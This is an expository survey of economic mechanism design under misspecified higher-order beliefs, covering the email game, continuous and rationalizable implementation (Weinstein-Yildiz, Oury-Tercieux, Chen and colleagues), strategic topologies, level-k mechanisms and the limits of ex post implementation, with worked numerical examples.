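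Economists call this notion of closeness the product topology. A sequence of types converges to t if, for each k, their kth-order beliefs converge to those of t. Higher levels may take longer to converge, so every type in the sequence can still differ greatly from t at some level. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, give two reasons to use this topology. First, a researcher can observe only finitely many levels of belief, which is especially plausible since the agents themselves have probably thought through only some of them. Second, it matches the usual idea of closeness in standard models, where two types are close if they saw nearly the same signals with nearly the same precision.

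Types that are close in this sense can behave very differently, as Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 with his email game. In Weinstein and Yildiz's version, Ann and Bob each decide whether to invest in a ferry company. An investor gets θ if the other invests too and θ − 1 if not, and someone who stays out gets 0. If θ is 0.4, investing is worthwhile when the other invests with probability above 0.6. When it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4, there is one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which both stay out, so both actions are rationalizable.

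Now suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only Ann learns which. If it is 0.4, her computer emails Bob's, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email is lost with probability one half, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Ann and Bob each see only how many emails their own computer has sent and received.

If θ is −0.4, Ann stays out, because investing loses money whatever Bob does. If Bob has received nothing, either θ is −0.4 (probability 1/2) or Ann's first email went missing (1/4). He therefore thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that Ann is staying out, so he stays out too. If Ann has sent one email and heard nothing back, either her email went missing (1/4) or Bob's reply did (1/8). She therefore thinks there is a 2/3 chance that he received nothing and is staying out, so investing would bring her at most 0.4 − 0.67, which is negative.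 The same odds apply at every later step, so both stay out however many emails they have exchanged. If Bob's computer has received five emails and sent five, his beliefs match common knowledge of θ = 0.4 at the first ten levels, and he still stays out.

Replacing −0.4 with 1.2 reverses the result. At 1.2, Ann invests whatever Bob does. If Bob has received nothing, he thinks with probability 2/3 that θ is 1.2 and Ann is investing, so he invests. After that, each thinks with probability at least 2/3 that the other is investing, above the 0.6 they need. Some types very close to common knowledge must therefore stay out, while others must invest.

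### Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that the same thing happens in every finite game if the set of possible payoffs is rich enough. In their sense, an action is rationalizable for a type if it survives the usual deletion procedure, with the added requirement that the belief justifying the action agree with the type's own beliefs about payoffs and the others' types. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris called this interim correlated rationalizability.

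The theorem shows that if an action is rationalizable for a type from a finite type space, then there are types arbitrarily close to that type, in the product topology, for which this action is the only rationalizable one. The same is true of all types close enough to those. A type with two rationalizable actions therefore lies on the border between a region where only one of them is rationalizable and a region where only the other is. Any method of choosing between the two, such as an equilibrium refinement, has to give different answers on the two sides of that border.

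The proof generalises the email game argument. It assumes richness, meaning that for each action, some possible payoff parameter makes that action strictly dominant. Suppose investing is Ann's only best reply to some belief about payoffs and Bob's actions. The proof replaces each of Bob's actions in that belief with a type of Bob who is certain of a parameter that makes the action dominant. The resulting type of Ann has the same beliefs about payoffs but can expect only one action from each type of Bob, so she must invest. Replacing the types with dominant actions with new types built this way produces types whose beliefs match at the second level too, and the construction can continue to any level.

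Types near the border can arise from small errors in observing θ, not only from a strange email system. In a 1993 model by Carlsson and van Damme, Ann and Bob each see θ with a tiny error. Investing is the only rationalizable action for someone who sees a value above one half, and staying out is the only one below that, so they must stay out if they see 0.4. In 2000, Morris and Shin added a public forecast of θ. If the forecast is high enough, people who see 0.4 must invest instead.

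The answer changes if nearby models must also have similar initial probabilities. In both email games, θ had only an even chance of being 0.4 at the start, whereas with common knowledge it is certain to be 0.4. Kajii and Morris imposed this requirement, and by their standard there is a nearby model in which both players must stay out but none in which both must invest. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this approach where there really was an earlier stage with known probabilities, but their own theorem is meant for people who simply have beliefs, without such a stage.

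The richness assumption is more open to criticism. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, points out that it relaxes all common knowledge about payoffs, which makes the robustness test needlessly demanding in many settings. The assumption is especially hard to defend in implementation theory, because the planner invents the messages and there is no obvious reason why anyone would find one particular message dominant whatever outcome follows.

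### One equilibrium that extends to the neighbours

Oury and Tercieux start from a finite type space T̄, the planner's model, and a function f that assigns an outcome to each profile of types in it. A larger model T contains T̄ if it includes all the types in T̄ and leaves their beliefs unchanged. A mechanism (M, g) continuously implements f if, for every larger model T, the game has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium σ in which the types in T̄ do not randomise and

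g(σ(t[n])) → f(t̄) whenever t[n] → t̄

for every profile t̄ in T̄ and every sequence of profiles t[n] in T, with convergence in the product topology. Since the sequence may stay at t̄ itself, the outcome at the planner's own types must be exactly right.

Continuous implementation is a form of partial implementation. The game may have other equilibria with bad outcomes, and the good equilibrium may differ from one larger model to another. Unlike robust implementation, continuous implementation requires nothing of types far from the planner's model. But the same mechanism must work for all larger models, and within each model a single equilibrium must work for all nearby types. The strict version also requires each type in T̄ to do strictly worse by sending any message other than its equilibrium one.

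Most partial implementation is comparatively easy. With three informed agents, a planner can partially implement every f by disregarding a lone dissenter. But in the 2009 working-paper version of *Continuous Implementation*, Oury and Tercieux prove that under complete information a planner can continuously implement f only if f satisfies Maskin monotonicity. Maskin needed this condition to exclude every bad equilibrium, yet it is necessary here even though continuous implementation doesn't require excluding bad equilibria.

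### A mechanism that fails

Chen and colleagues adapt an example from that working paper. A painting is worth either 50 or 30 to each of two people, Ann and Bob. Each knows their own value and believes with probability 0.98 that the other's is different. If the values differ, the planner wants to give the painting for free to the person who values it at 50. If they are the same, the planner wants nobody to get it and both to pay 40. The goal is odd, but it makes the reasoning easy to follow.

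The direct mechanism asks agents for their values, so each agent in effect says "mine" (my value is 50) or "yours" (my value is 30). If the answers differ, the painting goes to the agent who said "mine", and if they match, both agents pay 40. Honesty is a strict equilibrium because an agent who lies will probably give the same answer as the other agent and pay 40. But it is also a strict equilibrium for Ann always to say "mine" and Bob always to say "yours", so both messages are rationalizable at both values.

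This defeats continuity when we add people who are not in the planner's model. A first-stage Bob values the painting at 50 and is certain that Ann is one of the planner's types and also values it at 50. He expects her to say "mine", so he says "yours" to avoid paying 40. A first-stage Ann values it at 30 and is certain that Bob is one of the planner's types and also values it at 30. She expects him to say "yours", so she says "mine".

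A second-stage Ann values the painting at 30. Like the planner's type with that value, she thinks Bob's value is 50 with probability 0.98. But she thinks he is a first-stage Bob if it is 50 and one of the planner's types if it is 30. Either way he says "yours", so she says "mine". A second-stage Bob thinks Ann is a first-stage Ann with probability 0.98, and otherwise one of the planner's types with a value of 50. He expects her to say "mine", so he says "yours". People at the third stage have the same beliefs about people at the second, and so on.

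At every stage, Ann says "mine" and Bob says "yours", so the painting goes to Ann although Bob values it more. People at the second stage share the first-level beliefs of the planner's types, and people at the eleventh stage share their first ten levels of beliefs. These people converge to the planner's types, but the outcome stays wrong. No other equilibrium avoids this, because the mechanism produces f at the planner's types only if those types are honest, and their honesty determines what everyone else does. Everyone in this example knows their own value, and nobody prefers a message for its own sake.

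### From one equilibrium to every rationalizable message

Oury and Tercieux's general proof, in the *Supplement to "Continuous Implementation"* (2012), follows the same lines. Let σ̄ be the equilibrium that the planner's types play.

The first step finds, for each relevant message, a type who sends it. The planner's types already send some of these messages in σ̄. If another message is a best reply to some belief about payoffs and about messages with known senders, we add a type who has the same belief about payoffs and the corresponding belief about the senders. That type sends the new message. Repeating this until no new messages appear gives a set M(σ̄), which contains every best reply to any belief about messages in the set. Each message in M(σ̄) has a type who sends it in any equilibrium that follows σ̄ on the planner's model, though these types may have beliefs quite unlike those in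 the planner's model. In the painting example the first step adds nothing, because the planner's types already send both messages.

The second step finds types that send the same messages but have beliefs closer to those of the planner's types. Let m be a message in M(σ̄) that is rationalizable for a planner's type t̄ when only messages in M(σ̄) are allowed. Since m survives the first round of deletion, it is a best reply to a belief that agrees with t̄ about payoffs. We add a type that holds this belief but expects each message to come from the type found to send it in the first step. The added type sends m, and its first-order beliefs match those of t̄. Since m also survives the second round, it is a best reply to a belief that pairs each of the others' types only with messages that survived the first round for that type. Replacing the type in each pair with the one just added for that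 pair gives a type that sends m and matches the first two orders of t̄'s beliefs. Repeating this for ℓ rounds gives a type that sends m and matches the first ℓ orders.

For any profile m of rationalizable messages at a profile t̄, there are types that converge to t̄ and always send m. Their outcome is g(m), but continuity requires it to converge to f(t̄), so g(m) must equal f(t̄). Every profile of rationalizable messages must therefore give the right outcome, even though the planner asked for only one good equilibrium. This holds for the mechanism restricted to M(σ̄), so a planner with a continuous mechanism may have to drop some messages to get full implementation.

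### Ties, costs and finite mechanisms

The construction works only if each added type has a single best reply. If m ties with another message, the added type could send the other one. Oury and Tercieux therefore assume that messages can have small costs. Some people might, for example, find one form slightly easier to fill in than another. In the planner's model, everyone is certain that costs play no role, but for each message there is a possible state in which it costs less than all the others. An added type gives probability ε to the state in which m costs least, which breaks the tie, and the type still converges to t̄ as ε shrinks. This assumption is much milder than richness, because the cost never has to outweigh an agent's interest in the outcome.

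Under this assumption, Oury and Tercieux prove that some finite mechanism continuously implements f if and only if some finite mechanism fully implements f in rationalizable messages. The "only if" part also holds for mechanisms with countably many messages.

Oury and Tercieux also prove a result for the strict version, which does not need costs. In a strict equilibrium, a message that some type in the planner's model sends is that type's only best reply, so mixing in a small amount of that type's beliefs breaks a tie in favour of the message. This argument doesn't work for messages that no type in the model sends. For general mechanisms, they show instead that f must satisfy interim rationalizable monotonicity, another condition on rewards for whistle-blowers. If the planner also has a suitable punishment for each agent, whatever that agent believes, the condition is sufficient for rationalizable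 implementation.

The "if" part of the theorem about finite mechanisms is easier to prove. Suppose that every rationalizable message in a finite mechanism gives the right outcome at the planner's types. In any larger model, assign each planner's type one of its rationalizable messages and let the remaining types play an equilibrium among themselves given these assignments, which exists by a standard fixed-point argument. Each planner's type is certain that the others are planner's types who send rationalizable messages, so all its best replies are rationalizable. Against such messages, every rationalizable message leads to f and so gives the same payoff, so the assigned message is also a best reply.

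Now take types that converge to a planner's type t̄. The first k rounds of deletion depend only on the first k levels of beliefs. With finitely many messages and planner's types, deletion in the planner's model ends after some number of rounds K. A deleted message is not the best choice under any belief that the procedure allows. These beliefs form a closed and bounded set, so the deleted message falls short of the best one by at least some positive amount. If a type's first K levels of beliefs are close enough to those of t̄, the message still falls short, and the procedure deletes it for that type too. Nearby types therefore have no rationalizable messages that t̄ does not have, a property called upper hemicontinuity. Equilibrium messages are rationalizable, so types close enough to t̄ produce exactly the outcome f(t̄).

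With infinitely many messages, the margins can shrink towards zero and deletion may never end, so the proof fails. According to *Interim Rationalizable Implementation of Functions* (Kunimoto, Saran and Serrano, 2020), Di Tillio showed in 2011 that a finite mechanism that implements f in rationalizable messages also implements it continuously, but whether this extends to infinite mechanisms is an open question.

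### A third message

The planner in the painting example can succeed by adding a third message, "mine+". The table shows an agent's payoff from each pair of messages, where v is the agent's value for the painting.

| | Other says "mine" | Other says "yours" | Other says "mine+" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent says "mine" | −40 | v | −40 |
| Agent says "yours" | 0 | −40 | −35 |
| Agent says "mine+" | v − 35 | 0 | −30 if v is 50, −50 if v is 30 |

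An agent who says "mine+" when the other says "mine" gets the painting for 35. If both say "mine+", the planner punishes both. The four cells for "mine" and "yours" are the same as in the direct mechanism.

If an agent's value v is 50, "mine+" is always better than "yours". Depending on the other agent's message, it gives 15 rather than 0, 0 rather than −40, or −30 rather than −35. The first round of deletion removes "yours" for agents with high values. An agent with a value of 30 thinks with probability 0.98 that the other's value is 50 and that the other will say "mine" or "mine+". Against either message, "yours" is better than both alternatives by at least 5. If the other's value is 30, "yours" could be worse by up to 70. The expected advantage of "yours" is therefore at least 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 70 = 3.5, so it is the only message left for agents with low values.

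In the third round, an agent with a value of 50 expects the other to say "yours" with probability 0.98, in which case the agent gets 50 from "mine" and 0 from "mine+". Otherwise "mine" is worse by at most 55, so it still has the higher expected payoff. Only "mine" is left, and the outcome is the one the planner wants for every combination of values.

The three rounds depend only on agents' first two levels of beliefs. An agent with a value of 30 says "yours" if she is more than 14/15 sure that the other's value is 50. An agent with a value of 50 says "mine" if he thinks there is at least a 53 per cent chance that the other has a value of 30 and is that sure. The chain of mistaken people no longer spreads, because a first-stage Bob, who is certain that Ann's value is 50, won't say "yours". From the third stage on, everyone sends the message the planner wants.

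No type in the planner's model sends the message "mine+", but its availability gives an agent with a high value a better option than conceding. Chen and colleagues use the example to show that the revelation principle fails for continuous implementation. If f is continuously implementable but the direct mechanism does not continuously implement it, any mechanism that does must contain messages that none of the planner's types send.

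### An older meaning of the term

Other economists have used "continuous" to describe the mechanism itself. In *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), for example, a mechanism is continuous if each agent's strategies form a compact metric space and the outcome function g is continuous, so a small change in someone's message causes only a small change in the outcome. Requiring continuity can be a severe restriction. The paper proves that if two people choose a point between 0 and 1, and a continuous mechanism implements a Pareto optimal function in Nash equilibrium, then one of them is a dictator.

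That definition concerns messages, whereas Oury and Tercieux's concerns beliefs. Any function on a finite set is continuous, so every finite mechanism is continuous in the older sense. This includes both mechanisms for the painting, but only the one with three messages continuously implements the planner's goal.

### What planners can implement in rationalizable messages

By Oury and Tercieux's theorem, what a planner can continuously implement depends on what rationalizable implementation allows. For complete information, *Rationalizable Implementation* (Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux 2011) shows that a strict form of Maskin monotonicity is necessary for rationalizable implementation. Maskin's original condition allows the whistle-blower to be indifferent between the reward and the outcome of an honest report, while the strict form requires her to prefer the outcome of the honest report.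 If she is indifferent, a false accusation is a best reply and therefore a rationalizable message, even though a planner can disregard it in one particular equilibrium.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the strict condition is also sufficient if f chooses different outcomes in different states and never gives any agent their worst outcome. The second requirement ensures that the planner can always punish an agent. It rules out many ordinary problems, such as assigning houses to people who all rank them in the same order, because someone must get the worst house.

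Later work has removed this requirement. Jain and Lombardi (2022), in *On Interim Rationalizable Monotonicity*, credit full characterisations for complete information to Xiong, for three or more agents, and to a paper of their own with co-authors, which also covers two agents. The key is to remove lies in sequence, rather than some of every agent's messages in the first round. In one of Jain and Lombardi's examples with private information, Ann is indifferent among all outcomes in some states, so the planner cannot punish her there. But honesty is dominant for Bob, and once his lies are deleted, honesty is Ann's only best reply, so the direct mechanism implements f.

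With private information, the central condition is interim rationalizable monotonicity, a version of robust monotonicity for a given type space. For every pattern of misreports that could lead to a wrong outcome, some reward must give a type reason to reject the lie without tempting anyone when the others are honest. Types hold the beliefs that the planner's model gives them, whereas robust monotonicity allows any beliefs. Jain and Lombardi prove that this condition is exactly what rationalizable implementation requires if the mechanism must also have a pure equilibrium. It follows that every strictly continuously implementable function is rationalizably implementable, whether or not the planner has suitable punishments.

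The clause about equilibrium is needed. Oury and Tercieux claimed in a footnote that the condition is necessary for rationalizable implementation in general, but Kunimoto and colleagues give a counterexample. They find a weaker condition that is necessary and almost sufficient. Their mechanism lets Ann and Bob each ask for a reward and name a number n. It grants the reward with probability n/(1 + n) and otherwise gives a bad outcome. If Ann's belief about Bob's behavior makes some reward attractive, she can always do better by naming a higher number, so she has no best reply and the belief cannot justify any message. The surviving messages are best replies to other beliefs. They all give the right outcome, but no combination of them is an equilibrium.

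A planner cannot use this device for continuous implementation, which requires an equilibrium. Kunimoto and colleagues conclude that strict continuous implementation is more demanding than rationalizable implementation when the planner can use infinite mechanisms.

A planner who relies on such a mechanism also assumes that agents are rationalizable reasoners and nothing more. If agents usually settle into an equilibrium, the theory makes no prediction, because the mechanism has no equilibrium. Jain, Lombardi and Penta (2024), in *Strategically Robust Implementation*, therefore require that agents still have a best reply within any narrower set of rationalizable messages on which their expectations might settle. They prove, without further assumptions about preferences or outcomes, that a planner can implement f under this requirement if and only if f satisfies a condition they call iterative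 interim monotonicity. This condition is stricter than interim rationalizable monotonicity, and any mechanism that meets their requirement has an equilibrium that gives the right outcome.

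## How the continuity result changes with the errors allowed

Oury and Tercieux's theorem, which links continuous implementation to rationalizable implementation, relies on small message costs. A planner may doubt that agents care which message they send, but find it more plausible to have slightly misjudged how much agents value an outcome. *Continuous implementation with local payoff uncertainty* (Oury, 2015) uses this second kind of error instead. For each agent, outcome and state, there is another possible state in which the agent values that outcome more and every other outcome the same. In the planner's model, everyone is certain that these extra states do not arise, but nearby types may give them a small probability.

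A small error about payoffs is enough to break ties. Suppose Ann is indifferent between a message she expects to lead to the bridge and one she expects to lead to the ferry. A nearby type who sees a one-in-a-million chance that the bridge is worth more to her strictly prefers the first message. Oury proves that a planner with finite mechanisms can continuously implement f if and only if the planner can fully implement f in rationalizable messages. The restriction on f is therefore as severe as before, even if people care only about the outcome and not about which message they send.

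### An auction built for the wrong model

A planner who trusts the model would normally use a direct mechanism, because of the revelation principle. Chen and colleagues (2022) ask what happens when the model is slightly wrong. They require that, in every larger model, the direct mechanism has an equilibrium in which the planner's types report truthfully and the reports of nearby types converge to truthful ones.

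One of their examples is an auction for an oil-drilling licence, and the numbers here are for a small version of it. The tract holds oil worth 100 or nothing, with equal probability. Ann and Bob each run one test, which is right with probability 0.75. The licence is worth 90 on average if both tests are good, 50 if they disagree and 10 if both are bad. The government holds a second-price auction in which the only possible bids are 90 and 10, and a coin toss settles ties. It wants each bidder to bid 90 after a good test and 10 after a bad one.

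This is a strict equilibrium because, after a good test, a bid of 90 earns 15 on average and a bid of 10 earns 7.5, while after a bad test, a bid of 10 earns nothing and a bid of 90 loses 7.5. Another strict equilibrium has Bob always bidding 90 and Ann always bidding 10. Bob then pays 10 for a licence worth at least 25 to him, and Ann could win only by paying 90 for one worth at most 75 to her. So both bids are rationalizable after either test.

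Chen and colleagues prove that, when closeness is measured in the product topology, a direct mechanism passes their test if and only if the truth is each type's only rationalizable report. (They treat two reports as the same if the agent is always indifferent between them, and assume that the choice between them never affects the outcome.) The auction fails the test, as can be shown with a chain of mistaken people like the one in the painting example.

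A first-stage Bob has a bad test, so he puts the chance of oil at 0.25, but he is sure that Ann is a planner's type with a bad test whether or not there is oil. He expects to get a licence worth 25 for 10, so he bids 90. A first-stage Ann has a good test and is sure that Bob is a planner's type with a good test. She expects him to bid 90, so she bids 10. A second-stage Ann has a good test and agrees with the planner's model about the oil and Bob's test, but she thinks that if his test is bad, he is a first-stage Bob. She expects a bid of 90 either way, so she bids 10. The mistake then spreads through later stages as it did in the painting example. If Ann belongs to such a stage and both tests are good, Bob pays 10 instead of 90.

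The theorem holds without message costs or doubts about payoffs, because every report in a direct mechanism is strictly best for some type in the planner's model, and this is enough to break ties. Chen and colleagues give a necessary condition, but no full characterisation, for mechanisms with messages that none of these types send, such as "mine+" in the painting example.

### Errors that are small at every level

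The people in the oil chain are slightly mistaken in some senses but not in others. Someone at the hundredth stage gives probability 0.375 to meeting someone from the ninety-ninth, who makes the same kind of mistake about the ninety-eighth. The mistake never shrinks along the chain, but it moves to higher levels of belief, where the product topology gives it less weight.

The uniform-weak topology gives every level the same weight. It measures the distance between two types by their largest disagreement at any level,

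d(t, t′) = supₖ dᵏ(t, t′),

and by this measure nobody in the oil chain comes closer than 0.375 to the planner's types. With this kind of closeness, Chen and colleagues find that the direct mechanism passes if and only if honesty is strictly best for every planner's type, with the same exception for equivalent reports.

In the auction, an honest bid beats the other bid by 7.5 on average, but does worse by as much as 45 for some combination of Bob's bid and the true quantity of oil. If Ann gives weight 0.9 to the planner's model and the rest to anything at all, honesty is still better by at least 0.9 × 7.5 − 0.1 × 45 = 2.25. If Bob's beliefs are like hers, and each expects this of the other, honest bidding remains an equilibrium among such people. The strict preference for honesty matters because even a tiny chance of a case where lying does better is enough to make a type who is indifferent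 between the truth and a lie start lying.

In Chen and colleagues' own version, the law caps the number of tests. If everyone knows that nobody exceeds the cap, the auction works even if each buyer thinks there is a small chance that the other ran fewer tests. If buyers suspect each other of breaking the law and there is no upper bound on the number of tests, the doubts can spread as they do in the email game. The revelation principle also holds again under the finer measure. If any mechanism is continuous in this sense, the direct one is too, so the planner gains nothing from extra messages.

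### How much closeness is enough?

Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, call two types close if they act similarly in every game. For a given game and action, they find the smallest ε for which the action is ε-rationalizable, meaning that it survives repeated deletion when agents accept any payoff within ε of the best. A sequence of types converges to a limit type in their strategic topology if, for every game and action, this smallest ε converges to its value for the limit type.

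Convergence in the product topology guarantees that an action that is nearly rationalizable for types ever closer to t is also nearly rationalizable for t. But an action that is rationalizable for t may be far from rationalizable for the types near it. In the email game where both people stay out, investing is rationalizable when θ = 0.4 is common knowledge. For someone partway through the exchange, however, investing falls 0.27 short of a best reply, no matter how many emails have gone through.

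*Uniform topologies on types* (2010) describes the strategic topology as the one that restricts errors in higher-order beliefs as little as possible while keeping rationalizable behaviour continuous. It coincides with the uniform-weak topology around types from finite models, such as the planner's. The strategic topology is defined by behaviour in every game, which nobody can check, so *Characterizing the strategic impact of misspecified beliefs* (Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2017) translates the definition into conditions on the beliefs themselves. *Topologies on types* adds that finite models can approximate every type in the strategic topology, but not if they are required to have a common prior. A planner who considers only models with a common prior may therefore have none that is close to the people they face.

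These results rely on common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. With p = 1, it is essentially common knowledge. In the email game, once Ann has learned that θ is 0.4, this fact is common p-belief only for p up to one third, and further emails don't raise that limit, but investing requires a probability of 0.6.

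When agents share a prior, such closeness has two definitions. Monderer and Samet fix the prior and vary which states each agent can tell apart, while Kajii and Morris fix the types and vary the prior. Under both, two models are close if, with high probability, it is common p-belief, for p near one, that everyone's beliefs are nearly the same in the two models. Kajii and Morris conjectured in 1998 that the definitions agree once types are matched properly, and *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge* (Kambhampati 2025) proves it. A planner can thus use the same standard for errors about what agents observe and errors about probabilities.

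Both definitions preserve the payoffs of approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a little by deviating. No useful measure does this for exact equilibria in all games, because only identical models would then count as close, according to a result Kambhampati cites. The oil auction avoids this problem because honesty is better there by a large enough margin that it remains better despite small errors.

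This is a demanding requirement for the planner, because no survey could establish that a model is nearly right at every level of belief. Public facts can help more than surveys. If everyone sees inspectors enforce the cap on tests, and sees that everyone else sees it, that restricts beliefs at every level at once.

### People who know their own payoffs

Message costs and Oury's extra states both allow nearby types to have tastes that the planner's model rules out. Chen, Kunimoto and Sun (2023), in *Continuous implementation with payoff knowledge*, exclude such tastes by assuming that everyone knows how payoffs depend on payoff types, so only beliefs can differ from the model. They prove that a planner can continuously implement any function that makes honesty optimal in the planner's model, under a correlation condition that almost all models with interdependent values satisfy. The planner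 needs only arbitrarily small payments, though some are made in equilibrium. Robustness to errors of any size, by contrast, requires ex post incentive compatibility.

Knowledge of payoffs does not achieve this by itself. In the painting example everyone knew their own value, and the direct mechanism still failed. But a planner who can also use payments can ask a question that people will answer honestly whatever they believe about others. For example, the planner can ask Ann and Bob for their values and, with probability 0.01 for each, sell the painting at 40 to that person if they reported 50. A false report then costs 0.1 on average, both for the planner's types and for everyone in the chain of mistaken people. The planner can then split the main decision into a thousand pieces and fine the first person to contradict their opening report 0.09, as Abreu and Matsushima do. Repeated deletion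 leaves the planner's types with only honest reports. Since the mechanism is finite, the same is true of all types close enough to them.

This rough version leaves a 2 per cent chance that a test decides who gets the painting. The 2023 theorem replaces such errors with small payments. Sun (2015), in *Three Essays on Implementation Theory*, had shown for private values that any incentive compatible rule is fully implementable with small payments, through a mechanism whose unique equilibrium is robust to changes in higher-order beliefs. Interdependent values are harder, as Sun discussed, because what Ann would pay for the painting then depends on her beliefs about Bob. With correlation, small bets like Crémer and McLean's can distinguish payoff types and so replace the question about price.

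The result is compatible with Jehiel and colleagues' negative finding about multidimensional information, because they required the outcome to stay exactly the same at nearby beliefs, whereas continuous implementation only requires it to stay close.

### A few steps of reasoning

Doubts spread along these chains because each person correctly predicts the previous one. In experiments, people seldom reason more than three or four steps ahead. *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design* (de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2021) builds this limit into the theory. A level-1 agent gives a best reply to honest reports, a level-2 agent gives a best reply to level-1 agents, and so on up to some level K. The planner does not know anyone's level, so the mechanism must produce the right outcome for every combination of levels from 1 to K, and close to the right outcome at nearby types.

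They prove that a planner can achieve this if and only if f is continuous in types and telling the truth is optimal in the planner's model, and strictly optimal whenever a lie could change the outcome. Every function on a finite model is continuous, so only the incentive condition matters there. The result holds for any finite K and rules out every bad outcome at those levels, whereas Oury and Tercieux required only one good equilibrium.

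The paper's example is a sale. The good is worth nothing to the seller, and 50 or 60 to the buyer depending on its quality. In the planner's model both know the quality, and the planner wants them to trade at 25 if it is low and at 30 if it is high. Suppose the buyer reports a probability b that the quality is low, and the seller reports a probability s. They trade at 25 with probability bs, at 30 with probability (1 − b)(1 − s), and otherwise do not trade.

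We now add a chain of people, numbered from 2. Person 2 thinks low and high quality are equally likely and is sure the other person knows the quality is low. Each later person n thinks the quality is low with probability 1/n and is sure the other person is person n − 1. As n grows, these people converge to the planner's types who know the quality is high.

In equilibrium, person 2 expects the other person to report that the quality is certainly low, and reports the same to make sure they trade. Person 3 expects this of person 2 and does the same, and so on for every higher number. So two people numbered 1,000 trade at 25, even though each is 99.9 per cent sure that the quality is high. De Clippel and colleagues show that no mechanism with a strict equilibrium at the planner's types can avoid this discontinuity.

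The chain stops if people reason only up to level K. A level-1 seller with number 10 expects the buyer to report honestly, and thinks the buyer will report low quality with probability 1/9. She earns 30 × 8/9 = 26.7 on average if she reports that the quality is certainly high, and 25 × 1/9 = 2.8 if she reports that it is certainly low. She therefore reports high, as does a level-1 buyer with number 10. False reports of low quality reach number 3 at level 1, and number k + 2 at level k. Everyone with a number above K + 2 reports high, so they trade at 30. If K is 4, this starts with number 7, who still gives low quality a one-in-seven chance. The larger K is, the closer people must be to the planner's types before the outcome is right.

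De Clippel and colleagues trace the difference to one requirement of equilibrium, that honesty be optimal in the equivalent direct mechanism for every type in the larger model, including the mistaken ones. The resulting constraints link the types who are sure the quality is high to those who are sure it is low. Level-k reasoning imposes no such constraints on the types outside the planner's model.

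Continuity still requires care, because level-k behaviour can itself jump. A level-1 agent who is indifferent between two reports may choose based on some private detail. If that detail varies with the state, a level-2 agent can profit by betting on the correlation between the report and the state. In one of the paper's games, such a bet gains 1 for certain for types arbitrarily close to a particular type, but loses 0.25 on average for that type itself, for which the detail is the same in both states. A mechanism that gives the right outcome at all levels in the planner's model may therefore fail in nearby models, so the proof requires a careful choice of outcomes after reports that none of the planner's types would make.

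The result also depends on what agents initially expect others to do. The main theorem assumes that level-1 agents expect others to be honest. If they instead expect random messages, then outside settings with independent private values, the result also requires that types that f treats differently rank lotteries over outcomes differently. This condition fails in Jehiel and colleagues' multidimensional setting, so level-k reasoning helps there only if agents initially expect others' behavior to vary with those others' types.

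### Disagreeing about what is possible

Mechanisms with several stages are open to another kind of error, which can occur even when beliefs agree at every level. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, study agents who differ over which payoffs are possible at all. Their example is a naval battle of 1597, in which the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin met more than 120 Japanese warships with 13 vessels in a strait where the current reverses every few hours. The Japanese commanders did not consider that the current might reverse, even after seeing a skilled opponent accept such odds.

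When agents agree on which payoffs are possible, they can always find an explanation for a rational move. When they disagree, one agent, Ann, can make a move that is rational only under payoffs that another agent, Bob, has ruled out. Bob cannot explain the move as rational, so he may expect anything from Ann next, and she can exploit this. Forward induction assumes that agents treat surprising moves as rational for as long as they can. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that predictions based on it fail under arbitrarily small disagreements of this kind. Müller's staged mechanisms for virtual implementation get their extra power from forward induction, so the gain seems to require agents to agree exactly on which payoff types are possible.

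Predictions based on backward induction still hold, because they allow agents to treat a surprise as a mistake. But the staged mechanism for the buyer and seller who both know a good's value still fails. It failed because the buyer could revise his opinion of the good after an unexpected challenge, and the version of backward induction that holds here also allows that revision.

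## When the payoff functions are wrong

Robust implementation lets agents believe anything about one another, but the planner must still know how payoffs depend on payoff types. In the park example with three residents, the council sets its charges assuming that each resident's value puts a weight of 0.25 on the others' types. If the true weight is 0.3, and Ann expects her neighbours' types to total 1 and their reports to be honest, she gains by overstating her type by 0.05, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

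A council that discovered this error could recalculate the charges and make honesty optimal again, but this may not be possible if the planner's model leaves out a dimension of what people know.

### Two curves that have to match

Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, consider agents who can make payments and have multidimensional information and interdependent values. They prove that for generic payoff functions, every deterministic rule that is ex post incentive compatible is constant. The exceptions are special cases that a slight change in payoffs destroys.

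The reason is geometric, as an example with two agents and two outcomes shows. Ann knows a and b, and Bob knows s and t. A bridge would save Ann a and Bob s in haulage costs. It would also let them trade, which is worth bt to each, so the bridge is worth a + bt to Ann and s + bt to Bob.

Given Bob's report, Ann's payment can depend on her own report only through the decision, because otherwise she would pick the cheapest report that leads to the same decision. So she faces a price for the bridge that depends only on s and t, and the council builds when her value exceeds it. Bob likewise faces a price P(a, b).

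Now hold Bob's information fixed and draw a plane with a on one axis and b on the other. A curve separates the points where the council builds from those where it doesn't. Ann's value is constant along this curve, so when b rises by a small amount, a must fall by t times that amount. Bob's value must equal his price all along the same curve. The small step raises his value at the rate t, so his price must rise at that rate too:

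t = ∂P/∂b − t ∂P/∂a.

Next, we can hold Ann's information fixed at a point on the curve and change Bob's, raising t and lowering s so that the council stays on the verge of building. The slopes of P at Ann's point depend only on her information, so the same two slopes must satisfy the equation at every t. In this example they can, with ∂P/∂a = −1 and ∂P/∂b = 0. Bob's price is then K − a for some constant K, Ann's is K − s, and the council builds whenever a + s + bt is above K.

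But suppose that Ann's value also includes a term εbt² that the council has overlooked. The equation becomes

t = ∂P/∂b − (t + εt²) ∂P/∂a,

and no pair of slopes satisfies it at every t, however small ε is. Only constant rules are left. For most payoff functions the problem is the same. There is one equation for each of infinitely many values of Bob's information, and only four numbers to solve them with: the two coordinates of Ann's point and the two slopes. If Ann's information had one dimension, a single point on a line would separate building from not building, and there would be no slopes to match.

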